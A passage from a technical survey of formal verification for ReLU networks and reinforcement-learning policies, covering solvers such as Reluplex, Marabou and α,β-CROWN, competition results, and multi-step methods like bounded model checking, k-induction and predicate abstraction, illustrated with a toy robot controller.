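The solver can also derive bounds by working backwards from the forbidden behaviour. In query B, Q(wait) is at least 0.3, so Q(go) must be at least 0.3, and ReLU 1 must output at least 0.15. ReLU 1 is therefore active, and d − u is at least 0.15. Since u is at least 0.2, d must be at least 0.35, and since d is at most 0.5, u must be at most 0.35. The input to ReLU 2, u − d, is then at most 0, so ReLU 2 outputs 0. A solver that propagates bounds in both directions can determine the state of both ReLUs in query B this way, and it needs only one linear program to find a counterexample.

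Keeping a separate interval for each node loses information about how nodes depend on each other. The absolute-value network max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1, showed this earlier, when intervals could only bound the output by 2. A better method bounds each ReLU by straight lines. If the input z lies between a negative L and a positive U, the output h satisfies

h ≤ U · (z − L) / (U − L)

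For the two ReLUs of the absolute-value network this gives (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. Their sum is 1 for every x, so the bound on the output drops from 2 to its true maximum of 1. The analyses DeepPoly and CROWN carry linear expressions through the layers in this way.

Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU output h. If one ReLU in the absolute-value network gets slope 1 and the other gets slope 0, the network's lower bound is −1. Equal slopes give 0, the true minimum. The method α-CROWN optimises the slopes by gradient ascent.

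### How Reluplex repairs a ReLU

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a value so that all the equations hold. When a value falls outside its bounds, simplex changes another variable to bring it back, then recalculates the values that depend on the changed variable. If no variable can move in the required direction, the constraints cannot all be satisfied.

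The method of Katz and colleagues treats the input and output of a ReLU as two separate variables at first. Once simplex has satisfied the linear constraints, Reluplex looks for ReLUs whose output doesn't match their input and changes one of the two values. That may break a linear constraint, which simplex then has to repair. On query B, without the backward bounds above, the search can go like this:

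| Step | d | u | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | go | wait | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | go is below wait |
| Raise h₁ | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Neither ReLU output matches its input |
| Raise d | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | None |

The last row satisfies every constraint, so the solver returns SAT without a case split. This counterexample is a tie and lies at a corner of the triangle of violating inputs. Simplex moves variables only as far as the constraints require, so it often stops on a boundary.

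At the second step, Reluplex could instead have repaired ReLU 1 by setting h₁ back to 0. Then go would again fall below wait, and simplex would raise h₁ to 0.15, breaking ReLU 1 again. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits the query into an active and an inactive case when the count passes a limit. Kuper and colleagues call this lazy splitting, and it often lets the solver drop many ReLUs from the problem without changing the answer.

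### Marabou's additions

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex but has since replaced much of it. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a preprocessor that simplifies the query and tightens bounds, a component that analyses the network layer by layer, and a solver that manages the case splits. The layer-by-layer component can compute bounds in seven ways and uses DeepPoly/CROWN by default. It runs again at every new search state because a case split tightens some bounds, which may determine whether more ReLUs are active or inactive.

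Within each state, DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex as the default procedure. It first relaxes every undecided ReLU to the region between its linear bounds, then minimises a cost that adds up how far the ReLUs are from their correct outputs. In the second row of the trace, h₁ is 0.15 where it should be 0, so ReLU 1 would contribute 0.15. A cost of zero means that every ReLU is correct and the solver has found a counterexample. If the cost stays above zero, the solver splits on the ReLU that it estimates affects the cost most. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms Reluplex in their experiments and that it provably converges to a satisfying assignment if one exists.

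Marabou 2.0 also reduces the computation needed for each split. The output h of a ReLU is never below 0 or its input z, so the preprocessor adds a variable a = h − z with a ≥ 0. The active case then needs only the new bound a ≤ 0, and the inactive case needs only h ≤ 0. Neither case adds an equation, so simplex can keep its tableau (the table of coefficients). Wu and colleagues found that this cut the running time of their simplex engine by more than half.

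Marabou can divide the query among several processors. By default it splits the input intervals when there are at most ten inputs, and otherwise it splits on ReLUs. In query B, splitting d at 0.25 creates a lower half in which Q(go) is at most 0.1, so the bounds immediately rule out a violation there. The upper half contains the counterexample. Marabou can answer SAT as soon as it finds a counterexample in either half, but it must rule out both before answering UNSAT. Because DeepSoI makes random choices, Marabou can also run the whole query on every processor with different random seeds and take the first answer.

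### Why the number of cases can grow exponentially

Katz and colleagues showed that these queries are NP-complete. Because the queries are in NP, a correct SAT answer is quick to confirm by solving a single linear program, given the right choice of active and inactive ReLUs. They are also NP-hard, which means that every problem in NP can be rewritten as such a query without becoming much larger.

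The rewriting can start from 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a set of test queries that encode 3-SAT problems as ReLU networks. Each network has one input per variable, one ReLU per clause and two more ReLUs per variable. A construction with these numbers represents "true" by 1 and "false" by 0. The example clause becomes

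ReLU(c − a − b)

This equals 1 if the clause is false, which happens only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and it equals 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. The network subtracts all the clause terms from 1 to give an output y₁, so y₁ ≥ 1 holds exactly when every clause is true. Inputs such as 0.5 would spoil the encoding. For each input x the network therefore also computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

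which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. A second output y₂ adds these terms up, and the query requires y₂ ≤ 0. An input that satisfies the query is then a solution to the 3-SAT problem. A solver that answered all ReLU queries quickly would also solve all 3-SAT problems quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

This describes the worst case. The competition used 100 such networks with up to 100 variables and allowed about 100 seconds for each. Four tools solved all 100, and nnenum solved 31.

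With n undecided ReLUs, the solver has up to 2ⁿ cases to check. At one millisecond per case, 20 undecided ReLUs would take up to about 17 minutes, and 40 up to about 35 years. Bounds usually rule out large groups of cases at once, so real searches can be far shorter.

Many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs also never occur in networks with few inputs. In a network with two inputs and a single layer of n ReLUs, each ReLU switches between active and inactive along a line in the plane, and n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. For 40 ReLUs, that is at most 821 regions, compared with about a trillion conceivable combinations. Dividing up the inputs therefore works well for a robot with two sensor readings, but is much less promising for a Q-network that reads thousands of pixels.

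Two networks that compute the same function can have different numbers of undecided ReLUs. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, adds undecided ReLUs to a network without changing the function it computes. On the 120 ReluSplitter queries in the 2026 competition, the baseline tool SuperSimple, which makes no case splits, solved 52, while α,β-CROWN, which does split, solved all 120.

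The arrangement of the neurons also affects how hard a network is to verify. In early experiments, Kuper and colleagues found that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones. They also point out that the developers of the collision-avoidance controller divided it into 45 small networks because of hardware limits, and that this made verification easier.

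### What takes time and what takes memory

Running time is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the average time per case. Tighter bounds reduce the number of cases but take longer to compute, so the most precise method isn't always the fastest. Marabou's methods for computing bounds range from simple interval arithmetic to solving a mixed-integer problem.

Memory use depends more on what the solver keeps than on how many cases it has examined. A depth-first search follows one branch to its end before starting the next, so it stores only the splits on the current branch and can run for days with little memory. A search that keeps many open cases, for instance to process them together on a graphics processor (GPU), needs space for all of them. The GPU machine in the 2026 competition had 24 GB of graphics memory.

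The tableau can be large before the search starts. For one collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, it has about 305 rows and 610 columns, which take 1.5 MB if the solver stores every entry as a 64-bit number. Stored the same way, the tableau for the much larger Atari Q-network would take about 3.4 GB. Solvers can use less memory by storing only the nonzero entries, but simplex steps tend to make zero entries nonzero. Earlier versions of Marabou saved the whole tableau at each split to return to it later. With 100 splits on the current branch, the saved copies would take 150 MB for the collision-avoidance network and 340 GB for the Atari network. Marabou 2.0 saves the bounds and the state of each ReLU instead.

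During a DPLL(T) search, the solver saves time by storing facts about impossible combinations so that it doesn't repeat a failed choice. These facts accumulate, and the solver can delete old ones to free memory, at the risk of repeating work. Proof certificates also take up memory. Marabou records a node for each search state, so the record keeps growing even in a depth-first search. When several solvers run in parallel, each needs its own working data.

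### SMT solvers and bound-propagation tools

The main alternative to an SMT solver is bound propagation with branch and bound. It also splits a query into cases, but it computes linear bounds for each case instead of solving the linear constraints exactly. The tool closes a case if the bounds rule out the forbidden behaviour and splits it again otherwise. A GPU can compute these bounds efficiently for many cases at once. The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. The β refers to a method that includes the choices already made about ReLUs in the bound calculation.

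The two families increasingly overlap. Marabou uses CROWN bounds by default, and α,β-CROWN can pass smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver. NeuralSAT combines a DPLL(T) search and stored facts with bound propagation, rather than relying only on an exact arithmetic check.

Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on reinforcement-learning policies with discrete actions and fully connected ReLU networks. The tasks were aircraft collision avoidance, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and steering an aircraft back into formation (Dubin's rejoin). Many tools performed similarly on collision avoidance. On the other tasks, bound-propagation tools consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew. All the queries were about robustness to sensor noise around a given state. Bounds tend to be tight in such small regions, so bound propagation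 may have less of an advantage on properties that cover a wide range of states.

The competition results are similar. According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou came second overall in 2023 and was the best tool running only on CPUs. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) ranked it third and α,β-CROWN first in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. Kaulen and colleagues don't list Marabou among the 2025 participants, and it was absent again in 2026. NeuralSAT came second in 2025, behind α,β-CROWN. Its results are therefore the best current evidence on how an SMT-style search compares, but they don't show how Marabou would perform today.

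The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 queries on 467 networks. The table compares α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with SuperSimple, which looks for a counterexample by following gradients and then tries to prove the property from bounds alone.

| Query set | Networks | Queries | Average time limit | α,β-CROWN solved | NeuralSAT solved | SuperSimple solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 45 | 186 | 116 s | 186 | 183 | 92 |
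| Computer systems, including video streaming (NN4Sys) | 11 | 194 | 111 s | 194 | 121 | 26 |
| Networks with added undecided ReLUs and their originals (ReluSplitter) | 104 | 120 | 180 s | 120 | 108 | 52 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2 | 200 | 100 s | 160 | 137 | 33 |
| Image classifiers trained for robustness | 6 | 60 | 360 s | 38 | 20 | 11 |
| Whole main track | 467 | 3,373 | 141 s | 3,164 | 2,637 | 1,551 |

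The collision-avoidance networks are the closest of these to a Q-network. The 186 queries about them include the property that Reluplex could not settle for four of the networks in 2017. In 2026 three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved every query within 116 seconds. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware, including GPUs.

SuperSimple's results indicate that proofs need case splits far more often than counterexamples do. Across the main track, it found 1,007 counterexamples, or 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Following the gradient is often enough to find a violation. In query B, for example, raising d and lowering u always increases Q(go) − Q(wait), so following the gradient from any starting point reaches the counterexample d = 0.5, u = 0.2. But bounds over a whole region are often too loose to prove a property without splits.

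NeuralSAT came fourth in 2026 but would have come third without its penalties. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties, 86 of them on a set of sentence classifiers. On that set, it had 573 accepted counterexamples. Adding the 86 penalised answers gives 659, close to the 662 violations that the leading tools found, so most of these penalties probably came from invalid or missing counterexamples for properties that really were violated, rather than from false proofs.

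Counts of solved queries also need careful interpretation when the correct answers are unknown. On a set of 200 queries about image-recognising transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The set's creators removed most queries with known counterexamples and warn that it may fail to expose an unsound verifier. ACT's result might reflect a real strength or an undetected error.

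An overall ranking of verification tools can hide how they differ on individual queries. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a study of neural network verification (NNV), found that the leading tools complemented each other more than any one of them dominated. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many queries that the other didn't. So it can be worth running a second tool on the queries that the first doesn't solve.

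Marzari and colleagues recommend SAT-based solvers for finding concrete counterexamples and relaxation-based tools such as α,β-CROWN for checking many states. The 2026 results give little support to the first recommendation, since α,β-CROWN found 1,182 valid counterexamples and the SAT-based NeuralSAT found 998.

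## Queries over several decisions

A single-decision query can prove that the robot never takes a certain action in a certain region, but not that it never crashes, because that also depends on where each action takes it. The example therefore needs rules for how each action changes the robot's situation. Suppose that "go" lowers the distance d by a step length s, and that "wait" gives the sensor time to settle and lowers the uncertainty u by 0.1, down to a minimum of 0. The robot crashes if d falls below 0.

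The robot obeys the ban "never go when d is at most 0.1", since Q(go) is then at most 0.2 and Q(wait) is at least 0.3. But with s = 0.2 it can still crash. At d = 0.18 and u = 0, where the ban does not apply, go scores 0.36 and wait scores 0.3, so the robot drives forward and ends at d = −0.02.

A wider ban, "never go when d is below s", would be enough for this robot, because waiting is always safe. In other systems, the last decision before a crash comes too late to prevent it. For example, a heavy vehicle approaching a wall at full speed will hit it whichever action the controller picks, and the mistake was made several decisions earlier. To find such mistakes, the query has to cover a sequence of decisions.

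### Bounded model checking

An engineer describes the system over time with three conditions. I(x) holds for the initial states, where a run may begin. T(x, x′) holds if the system can move from state x to state x′ in one decision. B(x) holds for the bad states, which for the robot means d < 0. The robot's transition condition T is

(go ≥ wait and d′ = d − s and u′ = u) or (wait ≥ go and d′ = d and u′ = max(0, u − 0.1))

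where go and wait are the network's scores at (d, u). Each use of T therefore brings in a complete copy of the network, with the same weights but its own variables. The minimum on u adds another ReLU, since max(0, u − 0.1) has exactly that form.

Bounded model checking searches for a violation within k decisions:

I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₀) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". A SAT answer includes a complete run from an initial state to a bad state. An UNSAT answer rules out a violation in the first k decisions, but not in later ones.

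Suppose that s = 0.2 and that the robot starts with d between 0.5 and 1 and u = 0. It then goes whenever d is above 0.15. After one decision d is at least 0.3, and after two it is at least 0.1, so the queries for k = 1 and k = 2 return UNSAT. The query for k = 3 returns SAT. For example, a robot that starts at d = 0.58 moves to 0.38, 0.18 and −0.02. Longer queries would also find crashes on the fourth move, from starts between 0.75 and 0.8, and on the fifth, from starts between 0.95 and 1.

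The three-step query has nine ReLUs, three for each decision. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak et al., 2021) points out that k consecutive uses of a network with n nodes raise the worst case from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ. It recommends starting with a small k and raising it as time permits.

The answer also depends on how accurately T models the environment. When an exact model is too complicated, Eliyahu and colleagues use a T that allows every real transition and possibly some impossible ones. As with an input box that is too large, an UNSAT result remains valid, but a counterexample may be spurious, meaning that it relies on a transition that can't happen.

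### Proofs for all time

With s = 0.1, one transition is enough to prove that the robot never crashes. The query describes any state in the unit square, one decision, and a crash:

0 ≤ d ≤ 1, 0 ≤ u ≤ 1, T((d, u), (d′, u′)), d′ < 0

This query returns UNSAT. The robot goes only if d − u is at least 0.15, so d is at least 0.15 before the move and at least 0.05 after it. Neither d nor u rises, and u stops at 0, so the next state is also in the unit square and the same argument applies to it. Therefore no start in the square leads to a crash, however long the robot runs.

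This proof needs little knowledge of the environment. The query still returns UNSAT if the wheels slip and "go" lowers d by any amount from 0.05 to 0.1, or if u jumps to any value between 0 and 1 after each decision.

The unit square is an inductive invariant here, which is a condition φ that holds at the start and that no transition can break. To prove safety with an invariant, an engineer runs three queries, and all of them must return UNSAT (¬ means "not"):

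I(x) ∧ ¬φ(x)

φ(x) ∧ T(x, x′) ∧ ¬φ(x′)

φ(x) ∧ B(x)

The first query checks that every initial state satisfies the invariant φ, the second that every transition preserves φ, and the third that φ excludes the bad states. Only the second query contains the network, and it needs just one copy of it. But the model of the environment has to cover every state that satisfies φ, including states that no real run reaches.

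With s = 0.2, the one-step query returns SAT at (0.18, 0). Whether the robot can reach this state depends on where it starts. From d = 0.58 and u = 0, it reaches (0.18, 0) and crashes. If its only possible start is (1, 0), it moves to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, then waits there forever, so it never visits (0.18, 0) and never crashes. In bounded model checking, every counterexample begins at an initial state, whereas a counterexample to an induction query may begin at any state.

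A narrower invariant can exclude the unreachable state. For the start (1, 0), one such invariant is "u = 0 and d is one of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1". This set contains the start and no crash, and each decision leads from one member to another or leaves the robot where it is. Such a set is easy to find for two variables but much harder for dozens. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that no algorithm can find a useful invariant in every case.

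The alternative is k-induction, which requires a longer safe history before the crash. It has a base query, which checks that the first k states of every run are safe, and a step query:

¬B(x₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ₋₁) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ B(xₖ)

If the base and step queries both return UNSAT, no run ever reaches a bad state, because a first bad state would have to follow k safe ones, which the step query rules out. The base query needs the initial states, while the step query needs a model of the environment that is valid from any safe state.

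For the robot with s = 0.2, k has to be fairly large. Suppose that the policy chooses "go" when the Q-values tie and that every safe state lies in the unit square. The longest run from a safe state to a crash then has 15 decisions, five "go" and ten "wait". One such run starts at (0.98, 1) and repeats two waits and a go until it crashes. The step query is therefore SAT up to k = 15 and UNSAT at k = 16. From (1, 0) the first 16 states are safe, so the proof succeeds, but it uses 16 copies of the network, while the proof with the invariant used one.

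If the query allows either action in a tie, no k is large enough. At (0.15, 0) the scores are equal, so the robot could wait any number of times without changing state, then go and crash. Counting every tie as a possible violation is the cautious choice for a single decision, but here it blocks a proof that would succeed with the robot's actual tie-breaking rule. The engineer can fix this by encoding that rule exactly or by requiring all states in the sequence to differ.

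### Requirements that something eventually happens

A robot that always waits never crashes, but it is useless. A liveness property rules out such behavior by requiring that something good eventually happens, for example that the robot eventually drives. Only an infinite run can violate a liveness property, but a query covers only finitely many steps. One solution is to search for a finite run in which the good thing never happens and the last state equals an earlier one. The system could then repeat the loop between those two states forever.

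To prove a liveness property, the solver can instead search for k consecutive states that are not good, starting from any state. If that query returns UNSAT, no run can avoid the good states for k decisions in a row, so none can avoid them forever. For the robot, the query covers all states with d at least 0.2. Ten consecutive waits are possible, for example from d = 0.2 and u = 1, but by then u has reached 0 and the robot goes. The query for eleven waits returns UNSAT, which proves that the robot always drives eventually while the obstacle is at least 0.2 away.

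### Models built from the laws of motion

In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues applied bounded model checking to a cart that balances a pole. The controller is a neural network that takes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation as input. It outputs a force directly, so it isn't a greedy policy over Q-values. The team received the network already trained and omits the details of its training.

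Linear arithmetic can't represent the network's S-shaped activation functions or the sines and cosines in the equations of motion. The researchers therefore used iSAT3, a solver that narrows intervals of possible values until it finds a contradiction or a small box that may contain a solution. Each decision covers 20 milliseconds, which the model divides into ten smaller steps to approximate the motion. The full encoding had over 400 constraints.

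With a limit of 900 seconds and 8,000 MB, the solver handled a simple reachability property for one decision in 2 seconds, for two in 95 seconds and for three in 660 seconds. It ran out of time at four decisions, and at ten it ran out of memory after about two minutes, with 16.7 million variables. Most of these variables described intermediate results that do not appear in the property. Scheibler and colleagues therefore added routines to iSAT3 that compute the network's output and the cart's motion as whole functions. The solver then handled 500 decisions in 75 seconds with about 69,000 variables.

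Those 500 decisions, reached only for the simple property, amount to ten seconds of balancing. For a harder property, which requires reasoning backwards from the outputs, the longest run Scheibler and colleagues report has ten decisions, or a fifth of a second. Rounding outwards also widens the intervals with every operation, so the 500-step query needed numbers with 1,024 bits of precision. The researchers conclude that the method still handles only very basic safety properties.

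In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) chose a problem and a network better suited to a solver. A small spacecraft has to dock with another in two dimensions. Its controller reads its position and velocity relative to the target and outputs two thrust forces. The researchers trained the controller with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly instead of learning Q-values. For a fixed time step, the standard approximate equations of orbital motion are linear, so the transitions can be expressed in linear arithmetic.

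The craft sometimes moves away from the target before it turns, so its distance doesn't fall at every step. Mandal and colleagues therefore proved the weaker condition that, after some number k of steps, either the distance or the speed has dropped by at least a fixed amount ε. They measured both as sums of absolute values, such as |x| + |y| for the distance, to keep the constraints piecewise linear. The speed can't keep dropping by ε without becoming negative, so the craft must eventually move closer to the target.

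The queries covered positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction. Dividing the subregions that took too long increased their number from 25 to 71. Marabou returned UNSAT for all of them, with k between 1 and 12. Half the subregions took less than two seconds, but the slowest took 72 minutes. Subregions close to the target were the hardest.

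The proof doesn't show that the craft ever docks. To show that, Mandal and colleagues would also have to prove that once the craft approaches the target, it keeps getting closer, which they leave to future work. The argument holds only if the condition is true at every state of the run, so it covers the craft only while it stays within the checked positions and velocities.

The original controller had two hidden layers of 256 nodes, and for many regions the solver found counterexamples at every k the researchers tried. They replaced it with a controller that had two layers of 20 ReLUs, rewarded it for reducing the distance measure used in the proof, and trained it from starts within 5 metres instead of 150. The success is therefore evidence for designing controllers with verification in mind, and weaker evidence about controllers trained without it.

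For the same docking problem, Mandal and colleagues also summarise a method that trains a second network, V, together with the controller. V gives every state a number, which must be at most β at the start and at least α, which is larger than β, in every unsafe state. While V is at most β and the craft has not reached the goal, each decision must lower V by at least ε. The states with V at most β then work like an invariant, since no decision can raise V to the unsafe level. V has a lower limit, so it can't keep falling and the craft must reach the goal. A solver checks each condition with a query over one transition, and training resumes with any counterexamples it finds. Mandal and colleagues report that the method gave both safety and liveness guarantees for docking.

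### Sliding windows instead of a full model

Nobody has a compact set of equations for the Internet, so Eliyahu and colleagues designed whiRL to work without one. The tool builds bounded queries and passes them to Marabou. They observed that many controllers for computer networks take the recent history of measurements as input. After each decision, the oldest measurement drops out, the others move along one place, and a new one enters. Consecutive inputs therefore share most of their measurements, however the rest of the network behaves.

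The main example is Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data. Its input holds three measurements from each of the last ten decisions: how fast the delay is changing, the delay relative to the lowest seen so far, and the ratio of data sent to data received. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative output lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. Consecutive inputs share 27 of their 30 numbers, so a query over ten decisions has 57 separate measurements instead of 300, which shrinks the search considerably.

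The window leaves the newest measurements almost unconstrained. For example, delays need not grow when Aurora sends too fast. An UNSAT result therefore holds for any real network, but a counterexample may describe a history that no real network would produce.

Aurora and the video-streaming controller Pensieve were trained by policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy itself, rather than by deep Q-learning (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*). Eliyahu and colleagues replaced Aurora's smooth activation functions with ReLUs and retrained it to similar rewards. Eliyahu's team also trained versions of Pensieve and the job scheduler DeepRM that always take the action with the highest output, because the originals produced a probability for each action. A solver treats such a policy just like the greedy policy of a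 Q-network. Multi-step queries on Q-networks themselves are rarer, but the next section covers some that check for loops in a Turtlebot robot's behaviour.

Amir and colleagues extended the tool to whiRL 2.0, which alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction. If the bounded query returns SAT, the property is false, and if the induction query returns UNSAT, it is true. Otherwise the tool raises k by one and tries again until it reaches a time limit. In both tools, k counts the copies of the network. The results for Aurora were:

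| Requirement | whiRL | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Good conditions: Aurora doesn't keep the same rate forever | No loop found up to k = 10 | – |
| Good conditions: it eventually raises the rate | Counterexample at k = 2 | Proof at k = 2, within seconds |
| Heavy data loss: it lowers the rate immediately | Counterexample at k = 1 | – |
| Heavy data loss: it eventually lowers the rate | No loop found up to k = 8, time limit of 24 hours reached at k = 9 and 10 | Proof at k = 5, in about 4.5 hours |

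The last row shows the advantage of induction. The whiRL queries for k = 7 and k = 8 took hours and excluded only short loops. The whiRL 2.0 query no longer requires the run to return to an earlier state, so its UNSAT answer at k = 5 covers every infinite run.

The two results in the second row can't both be correct for the same network and the same bounds. In the whiRL counterexample, Aurora keeps lowering its rate to the minimum under excellent conditions and stays there. Such a loop can repeat forever, so it would also satisfy the induction query at every k. Amir and colleagues state that they proved the property as Eliyahu and colleagues had formulated it. However, they describe it as one that whiRL had been unable to verify, when whiRL had refuted it. A differently retrained network or a different bound on the delays could explain the discrepancy. This row is weak evidence about whether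 the property holds for Aurora until someone runs both queries on one network.

Pensieve's input includes the number of video segments left, which falls with every decision, so no state can repeat and a search for loops finds nothing. Eliyahu and colleagues searched instead for sequences of k bad decisions. When downloads were fast, they found videos of up to 36 seconds for which Pensieve chose the lowest resolution every time. When downloads were slow, they found no video, up to k = 8, for which it always chose a resolution above the lowest. They suspect that the reward penalized interruptions heavily and did too little to encourage good picture quality.

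Amir and colleagues later reported a proof of the slow-download property with k = 1, in about 20 minutes. Their formal statement excludes only the highest resolution, whereas the earlier property excluded every resolution above the lowest. They checked download times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, but not the times in between. With k = 1, the query contains one copy of the network, so it covers a single decision, like the queries in the earlier sections.

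The DeepRM queries also needed only one decision, but whiRL 2.0 explained the results better. Eliyahu and colleagues had found cases where DeepRM tried to start a job although no processor or memory was free. Amir and colleagues let the resource use take any value and proved that whenever the queue holds identical jobs, DeepRM scores "start job 2" above "wait". The counterexamples were therefore part of a general pattern in which DeepRM never waits when the queued jobs are identical, however busy the machines are.

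whiRL 2.0 also searches for what Amir and colleagues call invariants. For example, it narrows down by repeated halving how sharply Aurora might cut its rate under excellent conditions. The queries behind these bounds contain one decision and no transition, so the results are useful facts about the policy but don't prove anything about long runs by themselves. Applied to several Aurora networks with similar training rewards, the search exposed different weaknesses. Some networks failed to slow down when the highest past ratio of data sent to data received was at least twice the lowest, while for others only the size of the ratios mattered.

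### Grouping states with predicates

Policy predicate abstraction covers runs of any length, although each query contains only one decision. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, 2022) describes the method for ReLU networks that choose the action with the highest output, so it applies to Q-networks.

The engineer chooses true-or-false conditions, called predicates, and groups all states that satisfy the same predicates into one abstract state. For the robot, the predicates d < 0 and d < 0.1 produce three groups: crashed, near and far. For each pair of groups and each action, an SMT solver then checks whether the first group contains a state where the policy picks that action and the action leads to the second group. The transitions it finds form a small graph, and if no path in the graph leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is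 safe.

With s = 0.1, the robot never goes from a near state, and going from a far state leaves d at 0.05 or more. The graph therefore has no arrow into "crashed", which again proves safety. With s = 0.2 and the boundary between near and far at d = 0.2, the graph has a path from far to near to crashed. This path is spurious for the start (1, 0), because the state that enters "near" is not the one that leaves it for "crashed". Induction has the same weakness, and the remedy is to add predicates that separate the two states. In Vinzent's account, the user still supplied the predicates, and automatic refinement remained future work.

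Running time depends mainly on the number of solver calls, which Vinzent reduces by running faster tests first. For example, if the policy never picks an action anywhere in a group, the method can skip all transitions from that group with that action. His state variables are whole numbers, but he lets them take fractional values so that Marabou can answer the query. If Marabou returns UNSAT, no whole-number solution exists either. If it returns a fractional solution, the method splits the range at that value and tries both sides. He reports that the approach can outperform both listing all reachable states and bounded model checking, but is practical only with these shortcuts.

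One limitation is that "safe" here includes policies that get stuck. Vinzent's policies may pick an action that is impossible in the current state, which ends the run. A policy that stops this way never reaches an unsafe state, so it passes the check.

### Comparing two copies on related inputs

Zangooei and colleagues use two copies of a network to compare a policy's actions on two similar inputs, x and x + δ, rather than at consecutive decisions. Their tool, diffRL, checks robustness and monotonicity. Robustness means that a small change in any of the inputs never changes the action by much. Monotonicity means that a change in one input never moves the action in the wrong direction, for instance that a faster connection never leads to a much lower video quality.

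For the robot, one possible monotonicity property is that a larger distance reading never makes it switch from go to wait. The query gives one copy of the network the input (d, u) and the other (d + δ, u), with δ between 0 and 0.1. It requires go ≥ wait in the first copy and wait > go in the second. The query is UNSAT because raising d never reduces go − wait.

A robustness requirement has to allow some changes of action. If d − u is just above 0.15, the robot goes, but a tiny change in either input can make it wait. The same happens with any policy of this kind that uses more than one action over a connected range of inputs, because two actions have equal scores somewhere in the range. Only a constant policy would therefore meet a requirement that the action never change. Zangooei and colleagues require only that the action not change by a large amount, which makes sense when the actions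 are ordered, like video resolutions.

Neither copy has a fixed action in advance, so diffRL runs a separate query for each forbidden pair of actions. For the pair (i, j), the query requires action i to have the highest output in the first copy and action j in the second:

L¹ᵢ ≥ L¹ₐ for every other action a, and L²ⱼ ≥ L²ₐ for every other action a

where L¹ and L² are the outputs of the two copies. This decomposition is exact: the property fails if any of the queries is SAT and holds if all are UNSAT.

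Pensieve has six resolutions, and the researchers set the tolerance at three levels. Six pairs of resolutions are at least three levels apart in a given direction, so each monotonicity property takes six queries. Robustness takes twelve because it forbids such changes in either direction. (Their text forbids changes of more than three levels, but their list of pairs includes changes of exactly three.) The radio controller CMARS, which divides mobile-network capacity among groups of users, takes 28 queries per monotonicity property in its 15-action version and 105 in its 30-action version. Robustness again takes twice as many.

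The solvers answered most Pensieve queries when Zangooei and colleagues limited each input to the middle 60% or 80% of its range. More queries ended as "unknown" over the full range. The narrower ranges exclude much of the input space, since restricting just ten inputs to 60% of their range leaves only 0.6% of the combined region.

Two versions of Pensieve, with about 103,000 and 27,000 parameters, had nearly identical reward curves during training, but the smaller one was easier to verify, with about 45% fewer unknown results. Zangooei and colleagues also repeated the queries during training. Violations generally became less frequent, but some queries changed from UNSAT to SAT.

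In one CMARS counterexample from a lightly loaded network, changing the inputs by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the allocation from 3 to 29 of the 30 units. Random tests around typical busy states would probably miss it. But each two-copy query covers only one decision per input, so it can't show whether the controller would correct the allocation at the next step.

whiRL's queries about heavy data loss allowed any ratio of data sent to data received from 2 upwards, so Zangooei and colleagues understate what it did when they describe earlier tools such as whiRL as limited to fixed inputs. diffRL also lets the first action vary. An engineer can check that a policy reacts sensibly to a change without knowing the right action for any state, which is useful in reinforcement learning because the right action is often unknown.

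## What solvers found in trained Q-networks

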